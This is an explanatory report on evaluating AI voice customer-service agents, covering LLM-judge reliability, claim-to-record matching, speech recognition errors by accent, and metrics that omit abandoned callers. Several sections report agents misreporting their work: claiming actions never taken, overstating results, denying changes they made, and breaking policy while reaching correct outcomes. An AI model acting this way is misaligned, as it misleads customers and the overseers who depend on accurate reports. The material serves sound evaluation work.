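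A classifier trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa, with an AUROC of about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain raised the AUROC to 0.83. The energy supplier would therefore need to collect its own false successes before it could train a useful classifier, and the surest way to find them is to check the account records.

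#### Do judges believe confident agents?

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence that the task is complete. Among failed conversations, three of the judges rated those with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. Doubting that the task was completed is reasonable when the agent admits failure, so the judges' mistake was to believe the confident agents.

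But confident language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. When Advani had a model rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts in only 11 of 45 cases. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, the agents wrote no closing messages, and the judges still reached an AUROC of only 0.54. They seem to have been poor at working out from a list of system requests whether the job was complete.

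The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models are old by now, so the numbers are a weak guide to what a judge bought today would catch.

### Later tests

Later results are mixed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 new conversations on tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks. The judge gave the same verdict 98 percent of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the database check on only 56 percent of conversations. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a booking or order when policy allowed no change. The judge passed at least ten of these.

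A stronger judge passed six of the 11. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule with no AI model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one was made. However, the rule took the right answer from the benchmark's answer key, which a company doesn't have for real calls.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) is more encouraging. Its judge could generally detect from the tool calls when an agent had claimed success without completing the task. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, and the judge detected that nothing was attached.

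A judge that can see the tool log can still miss a false claim. In one of Mohammadi's planted faults, the agent handled a refund correctly, then added that it had also cancelled the customer's subscription. Nothing in the log mentioned a subscription. The judge, a fairly small model told to check each step, found all six steps correct and passed the run. It almost always caught faults in the steps, but for three of the four invented statements in the test, it flagged only one of 42 runs. A company that relies on a judge should also ask it whether the tool log supports each thing the agent told the caller.

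### The right result by the wrong route

Checking the final record, by contrast, can pass a call in which the agent broke the rules. The supplier's agent might create the plan the caller wanted without first verifying the caller's identity, and the account would look the same as if the agent had verified it.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Three AI agents attempted each task four times. A GPT-5 judge, which had the company policy, the answer key and the whole conversation, then checked six things:

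- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it reported data such as prices accurately
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A success counted as "corrupt" if it failed any of the six checks. Removing corrupt successes changed the results considerably:

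| Agent | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean only | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes were corrupt, meaning the agent reached the right result but failed a procedural check. The share depended on the agent and the type of task. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking before the procedural checks were applied and lower afterward. GPT-5 reached the right result in all four attempts on 58 percent of the retail tasks, but it also passed the procedural checks in all four on only 24 percent.

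Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them. They did not do the same for the successes the judge had called clean, so the judge may have missed some violations. Their scoring also treats misdescribing a minor rule the same as skipping an authorisation, so the 78 percent of successes counted as corrupt did not necessarily all harm someone.

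The more recent *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher share in regulated services. It tested seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, utilities and four other sectors. The agents reached the right result in 582 of 840 runs, but broke at least one procedural requirement in 466 of those 582 (80 percent). A missing legal notice was enough to fail a run, regardless of the notice's practical importance.

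Most of these violations were in what the agent had said or left out. Of the 466 runs, the judge alone rejected 329, while fixed software checks alone rejected 38. A company therefore can't replace its judge with checks of records and tool logs. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read both the conversation and the tool calls and had a specific checklist for each task. It caught 83 of the 93 runs that a human expert had marked as failures, much better than the judges in Advani's study. But Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge's instructions, so it might do worse on new ones.

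A check of the final record can also miss a false claim. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which the agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the system refused. In one run the agent admitted the refusal, and in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. In both runs the agent later got permission and completed the delivery, so a check of the final state gave both a full score.

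### Matching claims with records

The supplier has no list of correct outcomes for its calls, but it can use the agent's statements to work out what its records should show. If the agent says it has created a plan for £40 a month, the account should contain that plan. The supplier can extract every such claim, allow time for processing, look for the matching record and count the claims that remain unmatched.

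Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, tried a version of this on simulated shopping conversations. A language model extracted each concrete claim and labelled it as an action, a number or a description. Software checked actions against the tool log, and numbers against prices, stock and cart contents. Only product descriptions went to an AI judge. Across eight agents, the rate of announced actions with no matching request in the tool log ranged from 5.0 to 15.8 percent. The researchers did not check the judge against human labels, but that mainly affects the results for product descriptions.

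#### Extracting the claims

On the supplier's calls, a model would list each completed action, promise and account figure the agent mentioned, with the exact quotation. "I can set up a plan" is an offer and doesn't count, whereas "I've set up your plan" does. The supplier then decides which record settles each kind of claim and when to look:

| What the agent said | Where to look | When to look |
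|---|---|---|
| "Your balance is £480." | Balance on the account at the time of the call | Immediately |
| "I've emailed you the terms." | Log of sent emails | After an hour |
| "Your plan is set up at £40 a month." | Active plan with that amount and start date | The next morning |
| "A colleague will call you by Friday." | Log of outgoing calls | Friday evening |

If the model misses a claim, nobody will check it. The supplier can have a person mark all the claims in 100 or so calls and compare them with the model's list. If the model finds only 80 percent of the claims, the count of false successes will be too low by about a fifth, assuming the missed claims are false as often as the others.

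#### Finding the matching record

Exact comparisons don't need an AI model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which each claim must cite its source. Software compares exact values with the stored ones, and a separate model, given only the claim and the cited passage, checks claims that need interpretation. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

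The company's record has to match the details of the agent's claim as well as the action. If the agent promised a plan for £40 a month, a record of a £50 plan does not match. A request in the tool log isn't enough, because the account system may have rejected it, as it did in the payment-plan call. The supplier also shouldn't accept a note that the agent wrote on the account, such as "payment plan agreed", because it only repeats the agent's claim.

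An agent can also overstate what a successful system reply means. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that unfaithful reports often claimed a broader result than the agent had actually achieved. On a payment-plan call, the account system might accept the agent's request but hold it until someone approves it. If the agent then tells the customer "your plan is set up," the claim is false even though the request went through.

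#### Allowing for delay

If the system creates plans overnight, a supplier that checks the account five minutes after the call may wrongly count them as missing. A claim should count as pending until its deadline has passed, and as unresolved if the supplier can't check it at all, for example because a log is missing. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) similarly accounts for late effects and reports unresolved outcomes separately.

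Checking too late causes the opposite error. The caller may notice the missing plan and ring back, and an employee may then create it. A week later the account contains the right plan, so the first call looks like a success. To avoid this, the supplier needs the account's history, including when each plan was created and by whom, not just its current state.

#### Counting what is left

Suppose the agent says it has set up a plan in 300 of the 400 payment-plan calls in a week. The next morning's check might give these results:

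| Result | Claims |
|---|---:|
| Plan exists as described | 276 |
| Plan exists, but the amount or date is different | 6 |
| No plan exists | 15 |
| Unresolved because of a missing log | 3 |

The agent's claim to have set up a plan was false in 21 of the 297 cases that the supplier could resolve, or 7.1 percent. If all three unresolved claims were also false, the rate would be 8 percent. Dividing by all 400 calls would make the rate look lower, because the agent made no such claim in 100 of them.

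Unlike a pass rate, this check identifies 21 people who believe something false about their debt. The supplier can correct their accounts before the first payment is due. It should also have someone review the calls, because some mismatches may come from errors in extracting the claims.

The supplier may be able to prevent many false successes by making the agent look up the account before it tells the caller that a plan exists. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this idea with agents that used design software. When the agents had to measure their work before declaring it finished, the number of faulty designs they presented as complete fell from 22 to 5 out of 156, though they also declared success less often. On a phone call, the extra lookup would add a short wait, which seems acceptable for something as serious as setting up a repayment plan.

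#### Starting from the records instead

Matching claims with records misses actions that the agent took but didn't mention, or even denied taking. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran 3,120 text conversations in a simulated bank. The agents claimed an action they hadn't taken in only 0.1 percent of conversations. However, every change they requested in the bank's system succeeded, so the test couldn't include a case like the rejected payment plan.

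The opposite error was common. In 26 percent of the 287 conversations in which an agent broke a rule, it told the customer it had not done something it had just done. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day withdrawal period. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it couldn't cancel the loan, which would look like a correct refusal to anyone reading only the messages.

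Huyut scripted the customer's second message and worded it as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denials. The four models were also of moderate size, so the rate may not hold for other models. But the check is simple enough to be worth adding. The supplier can list every change the agent made to an account and check whether the agent correctly told the caller about each one.

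Even matching in both directions won't catch an agent that makes a forbidden change and reports it accurately. To catch this, the supplier needs rules for tool logs like those described earlier, such as one that fails any call in which the agent opened an account before verifying the caller.

### Failures that leave no record

Some wrong answers change nothing in the company's systems. A caller might ask whether missing one instalment would end the payment plan, and the agent might wrongly say no. The supplier can compare general statements like this with its written policy, using a judge for the interpretation. Advice that depends on the caller's circumstances is harder to check. If the agent recommends a tariff without asking whether the caller charges an electric car at night, the account may not contain the facts needed to assess the advice.

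The same is true of things the agent should have said but didn't, such as that free debt advice is available. There is no claim to check against company records, so the supplier has to rely on a rubric question. Some callers also give up before the agent has claimed anything, and a repeat call may be the only sign that the first one failed.

Even when every claim is true, the caller may not get what they needed. Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* reports that nearly one in seven interactions that looked successful in its logs had failed the user, for instance because the agent was too slow or its answer was too hard to verify. Salesforce sells AI agents and doesn't explain how it decided which interactions had failed, so the figure is only a rough guide.

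Finally, the claim and the record can agree because both contain the same mistake. If the agent mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and the caller doesn't notice, the account will match what the agent said, and only the recording will show the error.

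## Checking what was heard and how the call sounded

A caller tells the energy supplier's voice agent, "I can manage fifteen a month." The speech recognition software writes "fifty", and the mistake carries through the rest of the call:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Caller says | £15 |
| Transcript shows | £50 |
| Agent requests from the account system | £50 |
| Account shows | £50 |
| Agent tells the caller | £50 |

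Suppose a caller offered £15 and the agent transcribed it as £50. A judge that relies on the agent's transcript would pass the call, because the transcript, the tool log and the account all show £50. The caller could have caught the mistake when the agent repeated the amount, but people can also mishear "fifty" as "fifteen" over the phone.

A mishearing is easier to find if the agent is a speech-to-speech system, because separate software usually produces the transcript. If the agent mishears the caller but that software doesn't, the transcript might show £15 and the account £50, and a judge that sees both can spot the difference. The transcript can also be wrong when the agent heard correctly, which can lead the judge to fail a good call.

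### What else a transcript leaves out

The agent's side of the transcript can also be wrong. In a cascade, it often contains the text the language model wrote, which the synthetic voice may not say correctly. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents for the software company ServiceNow and found that most such errors were in codes and similar items, where the voice swapped or dropped characters. A caller can't tell that a confirmation code is wrong.

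Callers also interrupt. If the agent generates three sentences about what to do after a missed payment and the caller cuts in during the first, the other two may stay in the transcript even though the caller never heard them. The judge would then give the agent credit for the whole explanation.

An ordinary transcript leaves out timing and tone. A twelve-second silence doesn't show, and two people talking over each other appear to take turns. "Fine, do that" reads the same whether the caller is satisfied or has given up. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* recommends scoring audio quality separately from content quality, since either can be poor when the other is good.

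### How often speech recognition gets it wrong

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. The best systems now average about 4.4 percent on a mixed set of recordings, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026). On spontaneous speech, which is closer to a phone call, the top system's error rate is between 5 and 12 percent. At 5 percent, the transcript of a caller who speaks 300 words would contain about 15 errors.

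Most transcription errors don't matter. Sierra's *μ-Bench*, a test of transcription on 250 phone conversations in five languages, points out that a dropped "uh" counts the same in the error rate as a wrong digit in a phone number. If the software mishears only the word "fifteen" in a 300-word call, the error rate is 0.3 percent, but the caller ends up with a plan they can't afford.

A more useful measure is how often the software correctly transcribes the names, amounts, dates and codes that the agent needs. Bogavelli and colleagues measured this for seven cascades. Those that got fewer than 70 percent of these items right completed 37 percent of their tasks on average, compared with 60 percent for the others. The cascades also used different language models, so transcription may not explain the whole gap.

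#### Differences by accent and language

In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English.

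The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. Many of the recordings were of people reading aloud, and some of the systems were not built mainly for English, so the figures can't be used to predict the error rate on a supplier's calls. But they are a reason not to assume that the next upgrade will close the gap. In the worst case, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper for English spoken with the accent of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Replacing one recogniser with another can cause many more errors for some callers even if most notice no change.

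The choice of system can matter more than the caller's accent. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) measured these word error rates on recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States:

| System | White | African American | Yakama (a Native American nation) | ChicanX (Mexican American) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
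| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |

Amazon's system made fewer errors with every group than the other three made with white speakers. It still made almost twice as many errors with ChicanX speakers as with white speakers. The companies may have changed their systems since. The best recogniser also depends on the language. Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, uses several recognisers because no single provider is best in all of the 70 or more languages it supports.

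Transcription errors can distort the pass rate in either direction. A garbled transcript may lead the judge to fail a call that went well, while a plausible mishearing, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", can hide a failure. Callers with one accent may therefore be getting worse service even if their pass rate is the same as everyone else's.

The supplier probably doesn't know its callers' accents, but it can run its own test. It could ask volunteers with a range of accents to phone the agent and read out the same list of names, dates and amounts, then count how many the agent records correctly. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the recogniser. The independent tester Artificial Analysis uses a similar test, τ-Entity, described in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. In each task, a voice agent has to obtain one exact value over the phone, and the task counts only if the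 agent gets the value right in all three audio conditions, two of which are deliberately difficult.

### How difficult audio affects the whole call

Transcription tests don't measure whether an agent recovers from a mishearing, for example by asking the caller to spell a name, so researchers simulate complete calls to test this.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapted 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks from tau2-bench so that agents had to complete them by voice. A language model wrote the caller's lines, including hesitations, and a synthetic voice spoke them. Software reduced the sound to telephone quality. For the harder calls, it also added background noise such as traffic or barking dogs, muffled the voice at times and dropped fragments of sound. The callers in these harder calls had various accents, coughed, spoke to other people in the room and sometimes interrupted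 the agent. After each call, the test compared the company's database with the correct result and checked what the agent had told the caller.

The three agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clean audio and American accents. With noise, other accents and interruptions, they completed 26 to 38 percent. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the same tasks in text, so switching from text to voice accounted for more of the drop than the noise, accents and interruptions did.

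To find out which difficulty cost most, Ray and colleagues added them one at a time to the retail tasks:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything added | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

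Accents lowered scores the most on average, but nearly all of that drop came from OpenAI's and xAI's agents. Google's agent lost one point from accents and 11 from interruptions. There were 114 retail tasks, so differences of a few points, including xAI's apparent gain from interruptions, could be due to chance. The accented voices were synthetic and may be easier or harder to understand than those of real people.

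Two people reviewed 91 failed calls and found that the biggest obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and then could not proceed. But when the audio was clean, reasoning errors were more common than transcription errors.

#### Accuracy and experience

Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems on 213 simulated calls about airline bookings, healthcare staff matters and IT support. They judged each call separately on accuracy and experience. To pass on accuracy, the agent had to complete the task, stick to the policy and the facts, and pronounce important details correctly. To pass on experience, it had to speak at the right times, keep its answers short and move the conversation forward.

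No system passed more than half its calls on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate, a cascade built on GPT-5.4, passed 50 percent of its calls on accuracy but less than 1 percent on experience, mainly because it kept callers waiting. OpenAI's speech-to-speech model GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 47 percent on accuracy and 57 percent on experience. A company that looked only at transcripts might rate the two systems about equally.

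The study also shows that one successful test call is weak evidence of reliability. Each system handled every scenario five times. The GPT-5.4 cascade passed on accuracy at least once in 81 percent of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five attempts averaged only 22 percent. The estimate is each scenario's pass rate raised to the fifth power, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five has an estimated 33 percent chance (0.8^5) of succeeding all five times. Across the 12 systems, the median gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 44 percentage points.

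For 90 of the scenarios, Bogavelli and colleagues repeated the calls with a French-accented caller, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. The share of tasks that cascades completed fell by an average of 10 points with the accent, 10 with the noise and 19 with both. The speech-to-speech systems had no significant loss of accuracy with the accent, and lost no more than 5 points on average with both. But xAI's agent, which is also a speech-to-speech system, lost 18 points to accents in the tests by Ray and colleagues, so not all such systems handle accents well. Bogavelli and colleagues used a single synthetic voice for the French accent, so some of the effect may be due to that voice rather than the accent.

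#### Calls to a simulated utility

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) followed their study of bank calls with *VAmoS Part Deux*, which tested 14 newer voice agents on calls much like the energy supplier's. Callers questioned bills, made payments and arranged instalments, with two to four requests per call. The agents completed between 17.3 and 44.7 percent of calls. The researchers deliberately chose difficult combinations of requests, so a supplier should expect higher completion rates on ordinary calls.

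Other people's speech did far more damage than noise:

| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---:|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Agents mistook speech from the television for the caller's, answered it, or stopped in the middle of their own replies. The integrations for at least two agents had noise reduction turned off, so better settings might help. But a supplier whose customers call from home should run tests with a television playing, and it should expect some transcripts to show a presenter's words as the caller's.

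Misheard names were common too. The simulated utility's identity check accepted names that sounded alike, and 336 of the 1,141 successful calls passed the check only because of this. If the check had required exact spelling, at least some of those callers would have had to try again or would have failed. The check still rejected "Kamila" for "Camila" because it required the first letter to match.

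#### Current scores

Voice agents are improving quickly. The best score on τ-Voice rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists Phonic 1.1 at 82.8 percent on a revised version of the test, followed by Phonic 1 at 79.9 percent and Gemini 4 Live at 75.0 percent. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The revised test uses only two caller voices, so a high score is little evidence that an agent can handle a wide range of accents.

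### Checks on the recording

The supplier can check its recordings in five ways. Three of them measure something, but all five leave something for a person or a model to judge:

| Check | What it measures | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Second transcription | How often two transcripts differ | Which one is right |
| Spoken and recorded values | Whether two amounts are equal | What the caller said, if the sound is unclear |
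| Timing | Seconds of delay, number of interruptions | Whether they harmed the call |
| Audio judge | Nothing directly | Whether the agent pronounced an amount correctly |
| Human listening | Nothing directly | Tone, clarity, whether the caller understood |

#### A second transcription

The second transcription should come from a different speech recogniser that receives only the audio. If it were also given the account record showing £50, it might use that figure to interpret an unclear word and repeat the first system's mistake.

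Suppose the supplier compares the two transcripts of each of 300 calls in which the agent set up a payment plan, and in 18 calls the transcripts differ on the figure the caller gave. Someone can settle most of these in well under an hour by listening to the few seconds around each figure.

In the other 282 calls, both systems may have made the same mistake, most likely when the line is bad or both handle the accent poorly. The supplier can estimate how often this happens by having a person listen to a random sample. If the person checks 60 of these calls and finds no errors, up to about 5 percent of the 282, or 14 calls, could still have a wrong figure.

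#### Comparing spoken and recorded values

Once the supplier knows what amount the caller said, software can compare it with the amounts in the tool log, the account and the agent's spoken confirmation. For the payment plan, the caller's amount would be £15 and the other three would be £50. OpenAI's guide recommends a similar comparison, starting from the source audio, in its example of a restaurant booking.

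Extracting numbers from speech is harder than comparing them. A caller might say "sixty-five fifty-two" for £65.52, or give a postcode that software mistakes for a quantity. Meyer and colleagues compared hand-written code with two language models on 744 checks of calls, and each model agreed with the code about 99 percent of the time. Reviewers who examined the disagreements found the models right in seven cases and the code right in eight. The supplier could run both and have a person review the cases where they differ.

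#### Delay and interruptions

Software can calculate these from the times at which each side starts and stops speaking:

- the delay between the end of the caller's turn and the agent's reply
- the share of turns in which the agent starts before the caller has finished
- how long the agent keeps talking after the caller interrupts
- the number of turns that the agent never answers

A single measure isn't enough to judge how well an agent takes turns in conversation. In tests by Ray and colleagues, OpenAI's agent reacted fastest, in 0.90 seconds on average, and always responded when it should have. But it correctly ignored only 6 percent of coughs, "mm-hmm"s and remarks to other people. xAI's agent was much better at ignoring these, but it interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns.

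An average can also hide a long delay. If an agent replies 20 times after 1.2 seconds and once after 14 seconds, its average delay is only 1.8 seconds. The supplier should record the longest delay on each call too. It should report replies that required a lookup in the account system separately, because callers will probably tolerate a longer wait for those.

Bogavelli and colleagues warn that imprecise time stamps can give the wrong response time, so it is safer to measure from the recording than from the agent's own logs. Errors in a call's record can also lead the judge to a wrong verdict. When Meyer and colleagues audited their judge's verdicts, the most common reason for wrongly failing a call was an outdated marker in the record of interruptions, which affected 17 calls.

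#### Judges that listen

Some AI models accept audio directly, so they can judge what a transcript leaves out. Bogavelli and colleagues used one to check whether the agent had correctly spoken the intended words, especially codes, dates and amounts. On this narrow question, the model's agreement with human listeners, measured by kappa, was 0.78, about the same as the 0.75 between two human linguists.

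The result doesn't show what share of mispronunciations the judge catches or how well it assesses tone. A model that processes the audio may still base its verdict on the words and miss a caller's irritation. The supplier can test for mispronunciations by creating 50 clips in which the text has "fifteen" but the voice says "fifty", mixing them with correct clips and counting how many the judge flags. To test tone, it would need recordings whose tone several people have rated.

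#### Human listening

People should listen to a random sample of whole calls, including those where the two transcripts agree and the timing looks normal. They should write down important names and amounts before reading the transcript, because it is easy to hear "fifty" after seeing it on the page. They can also judge whether a silence made the caller anxious, or whether an interruption stopped the caller from explaining something.

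A pleasant call is weak evidence that the agent completed its task. Artificial Analysis also has people hold live calls with pairs of agents and choose the one they prefer. The speech-to-speech model with the highest preference score, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74 percent of its tasks. Grok Voice 3.0 completed 95 percent but had a slightly lower preference score.

The simulated utility customers were even easier to satisfy. They thought their goal had been met on 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed on 1,122 (54 percent) of them. A reviewer with only the recording would hear the same reassurances as the caller, so reviewers need the company record open while they listen.

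## Counting the callers whom the score leaves out

The checks described so far all start from a call the company has on record. Some callers hear a busy signal, hang up during the greeting or lose the connection before recording starts, and these calls don't affect the pass rate.

A rate describes only the callers counted in its denominator. The energy supplier's 94 percent is 9,400 passed calls divided by 10,000 scored calls. If the phone network logged 11,400 incoming calls that same week, the judge passed only 82 percent of them. Nobody has reviewed the 1,400 unscored calls, though not all of them failed, since some people dial a wrong number or change their minds.

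Worse service can raise the pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 9,400 of 10,000 calls, or 94.0 percent. A software update then adds a long silence before the greeting, and 300 callers whose calls the judge would have flagged hang up before the agent speaks. The judge still passes 9,400 calls but now scores only 9,700, so the pass rate rises to 96.9 percent.

### Who drops out

A company can find most of the missing callers in some other record:

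| What happened | Why the call may have no proper score | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The call never connected | The voice agent never started | Phone network's log |
| The caller hung up during the greeting | The judge may skip very short calls | Phone network's log |
| The recording or transcript failed | The judge had nothing to grade | Agent's log, for calls without a transcript |
| The agent passed the caller to a human | The judge may skip the call or see only its first part | Human team's phone system |
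| The caller never got a survey | The satisfaction score covers only people who answered one | List of survey invitations |

Missing recordings probably aren't a random sample of calls. A crash that cuts off the caller may also destroy the recording, so the worst calls may be the most likely to be missing. Human reviewers who work from recordings miss these calls too. For example, TIGTA's auditors found that the tax agency had served 26 percent of callers poorly, but that figure excludes anyone whose call never produced a recording.

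Transfers to a human can hide failures too. If the judge is given only the part of the call before the transfer, it may pass the agent for a polite and justified transfer even if the caller then waited 40 minutes and gave up.

An abandonment rate may not include everyone who gives up. AWS's *Metric definitions in Amazon Connect* counts only people who hang up while waiting in a queue, and excludes those queued for a callback. That definition also leaves out callers who give up while talking to the voice agent.

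### Why containment rewards giving up

Containment, the share of calls that never reach a human, counts callers who give up as successes. In the week the supplier checked its payment plans, the agent said it had set up a plan in 300 of 400 calls, and 276 of those plans existed as described. Suppose 40 of the other 100 callers reached a human and 60 hung up without a plan. Containment is then 90 percent, although only 69 percent of callers have the plan the agent promised. If the supplier removed the option of speaking to a human and those 40 callers gave up too, containment would rise to 100 percent.

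Some vendors group abandoned conversations with resolved ones. Microsoft's *Bot dashboard*, a documentation page for its chat and voice contact-centre software, defines a conversation as "deflected" if the AI agent resolves the problem or the user abandons the conversation midway. An earlier version of the page described deflected conversations simply as ones the agent had resolved. BoldDesk, which sells customer-support software, also adds abandoned conversations to those the AI handled.

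A session can count as "resolved" even if the customer never confirmed it. The *Bot dashboard* page counts a session as resolved if the user answers yes to "Did that answer your question?" or doesn't answer at all. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* separates "resolved confirmed", where the user said yes, from "resolved implied". For agents that use generative AI to plan their steps, a session counts as "resolved implied" if it times out while the agent isn't waiting for a reply. Someone who reads a wrong answer and closes the chat window could therefore count as resolved. Many satisfied people also leave without confirming anything, so counting only the yes answers would miss them. Reporting the two groups separately makes more sense.

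Containment is still useful for planning, because it shows how many calls the human team didn't have to take.

### Waiting times at the US Social Security Administration

Accurate figures can also leave out a large part of what callers experience. In July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an audit of phone service at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General published the results that December in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors recalculated the monthly figures for the agency's national phone line for the year to September 2025 and found them accurate. The agency served 68 million callers that year, 65 percent more than the year before, and its average speed of answer went from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September.

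The average speed of answer is meant to show how long callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. If the estimated wait is longer than five minutes, the agency offers to call back. Anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes. The audit's figures for September 2025 show how much this matters:

| Measure | September 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Average speed of answer | 7 minutes |
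| Average wait of callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | About 62 minutes |

If 37 of every 100 callers wait 19 minutes and the other 63 count as zero, the average is 7 minutes. Counting 62 minutes for each of those 63 callers would raise it to 46. The split is an estimate, because some people wait on hold before accepting a callback offered later, and the agency counts that time. But most callers who spoke to an employee over the whole year did so through a callback, with 23.8 million getting one and 9.3 million staying on hold.

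The agency records a zero because these callers aren't actively waiting on hold. This is partly reasonable, since an hour spent cooking dinner is better than an hour spent listening to hold music. But the hour still matters to someone who needs an answer before an office closes.

The agency also stopped publishing callback waits in July 2025. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* says Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its published figures to avoid discouraging people from calling. Agency staff told the auditors that the choice of figures reflected what successive leaders considered most important for the public, and the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year. A long published wait might put some people off, but others could use it to decide when to call.

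#### The calls that ended without service

About 25 million calls ended without the caller getting any service, and the agency leaves all of them out of its waiting times. Some callers hung up while on hold, and some got a message to try again later. Others didn't pick up when the system tried three times to call them back. The rest never got their callback, because the agency cancels any still outstanding at the end of the day.

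It is better to count the unserved calls separately than to add these callers' waits to the average. In October 2024, callers who gave up had waited 26 minutes on average, while those who stayed on hold until someone answered had waited 51. Combining the two groups would make the wait on hold look shorter, even though one group got no help. The 25 million unserved calls came from fewer than 25 million people, because someone who gave up twice before getting through accounts for two of them.

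The phone figures also don't cover what happened elsewhere in the agency. In July 2025, the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the national phone line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month. Those employees couldn't serve office visitors that day. Managers said they had found no major problems in the offices, but the auditors didn't examine this.

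#### The callers that automation served

Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the year of the audit, up from about 300,000 the year before. One of the new features was a chatbot that answers 74 common questions over the phone. The agency reports that 87 percent of people who answered its post-call survey said it had resolved their issue on the first contact, but it offers the survey only to callers who speak to an employee. By the agency's count, automation alone served 34.7 million of the 67.8 million callers, so more than half of the people it served were not offered the survey. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, which collects comments about all its services, but only if they think to go there.

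It is also unclear how many of these people got what they needed. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system before giving a response or completing a task, and the agency counts those calls as abandoned. A caller who chose an option, heard an unhelpful answer and then hung up would apparently count as served.

Until April 2025, the agency also counted each response from the automated system as a separate call, so someone who asked how to replace a Social Security card and where to find an office counted as two calls. The SSA Office of the Inspector General considers the figures accurate from May onward. If the total for the year still includes the earlier counts, it overstates how many people automation served, and the 65 percent increase is also too high.

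### Surveys and resolution codes at the US tax agency

The Taxpayer Advocate Service is an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests. Its *MSP #3* recommends that the IRS adopt a measure for its chatbots and voicebots that covers the quality of service and whether the IRS resolved the taxpayer's issue. The IRS replied that it already runs surveys asking whether the taxpayer was satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with the issue.

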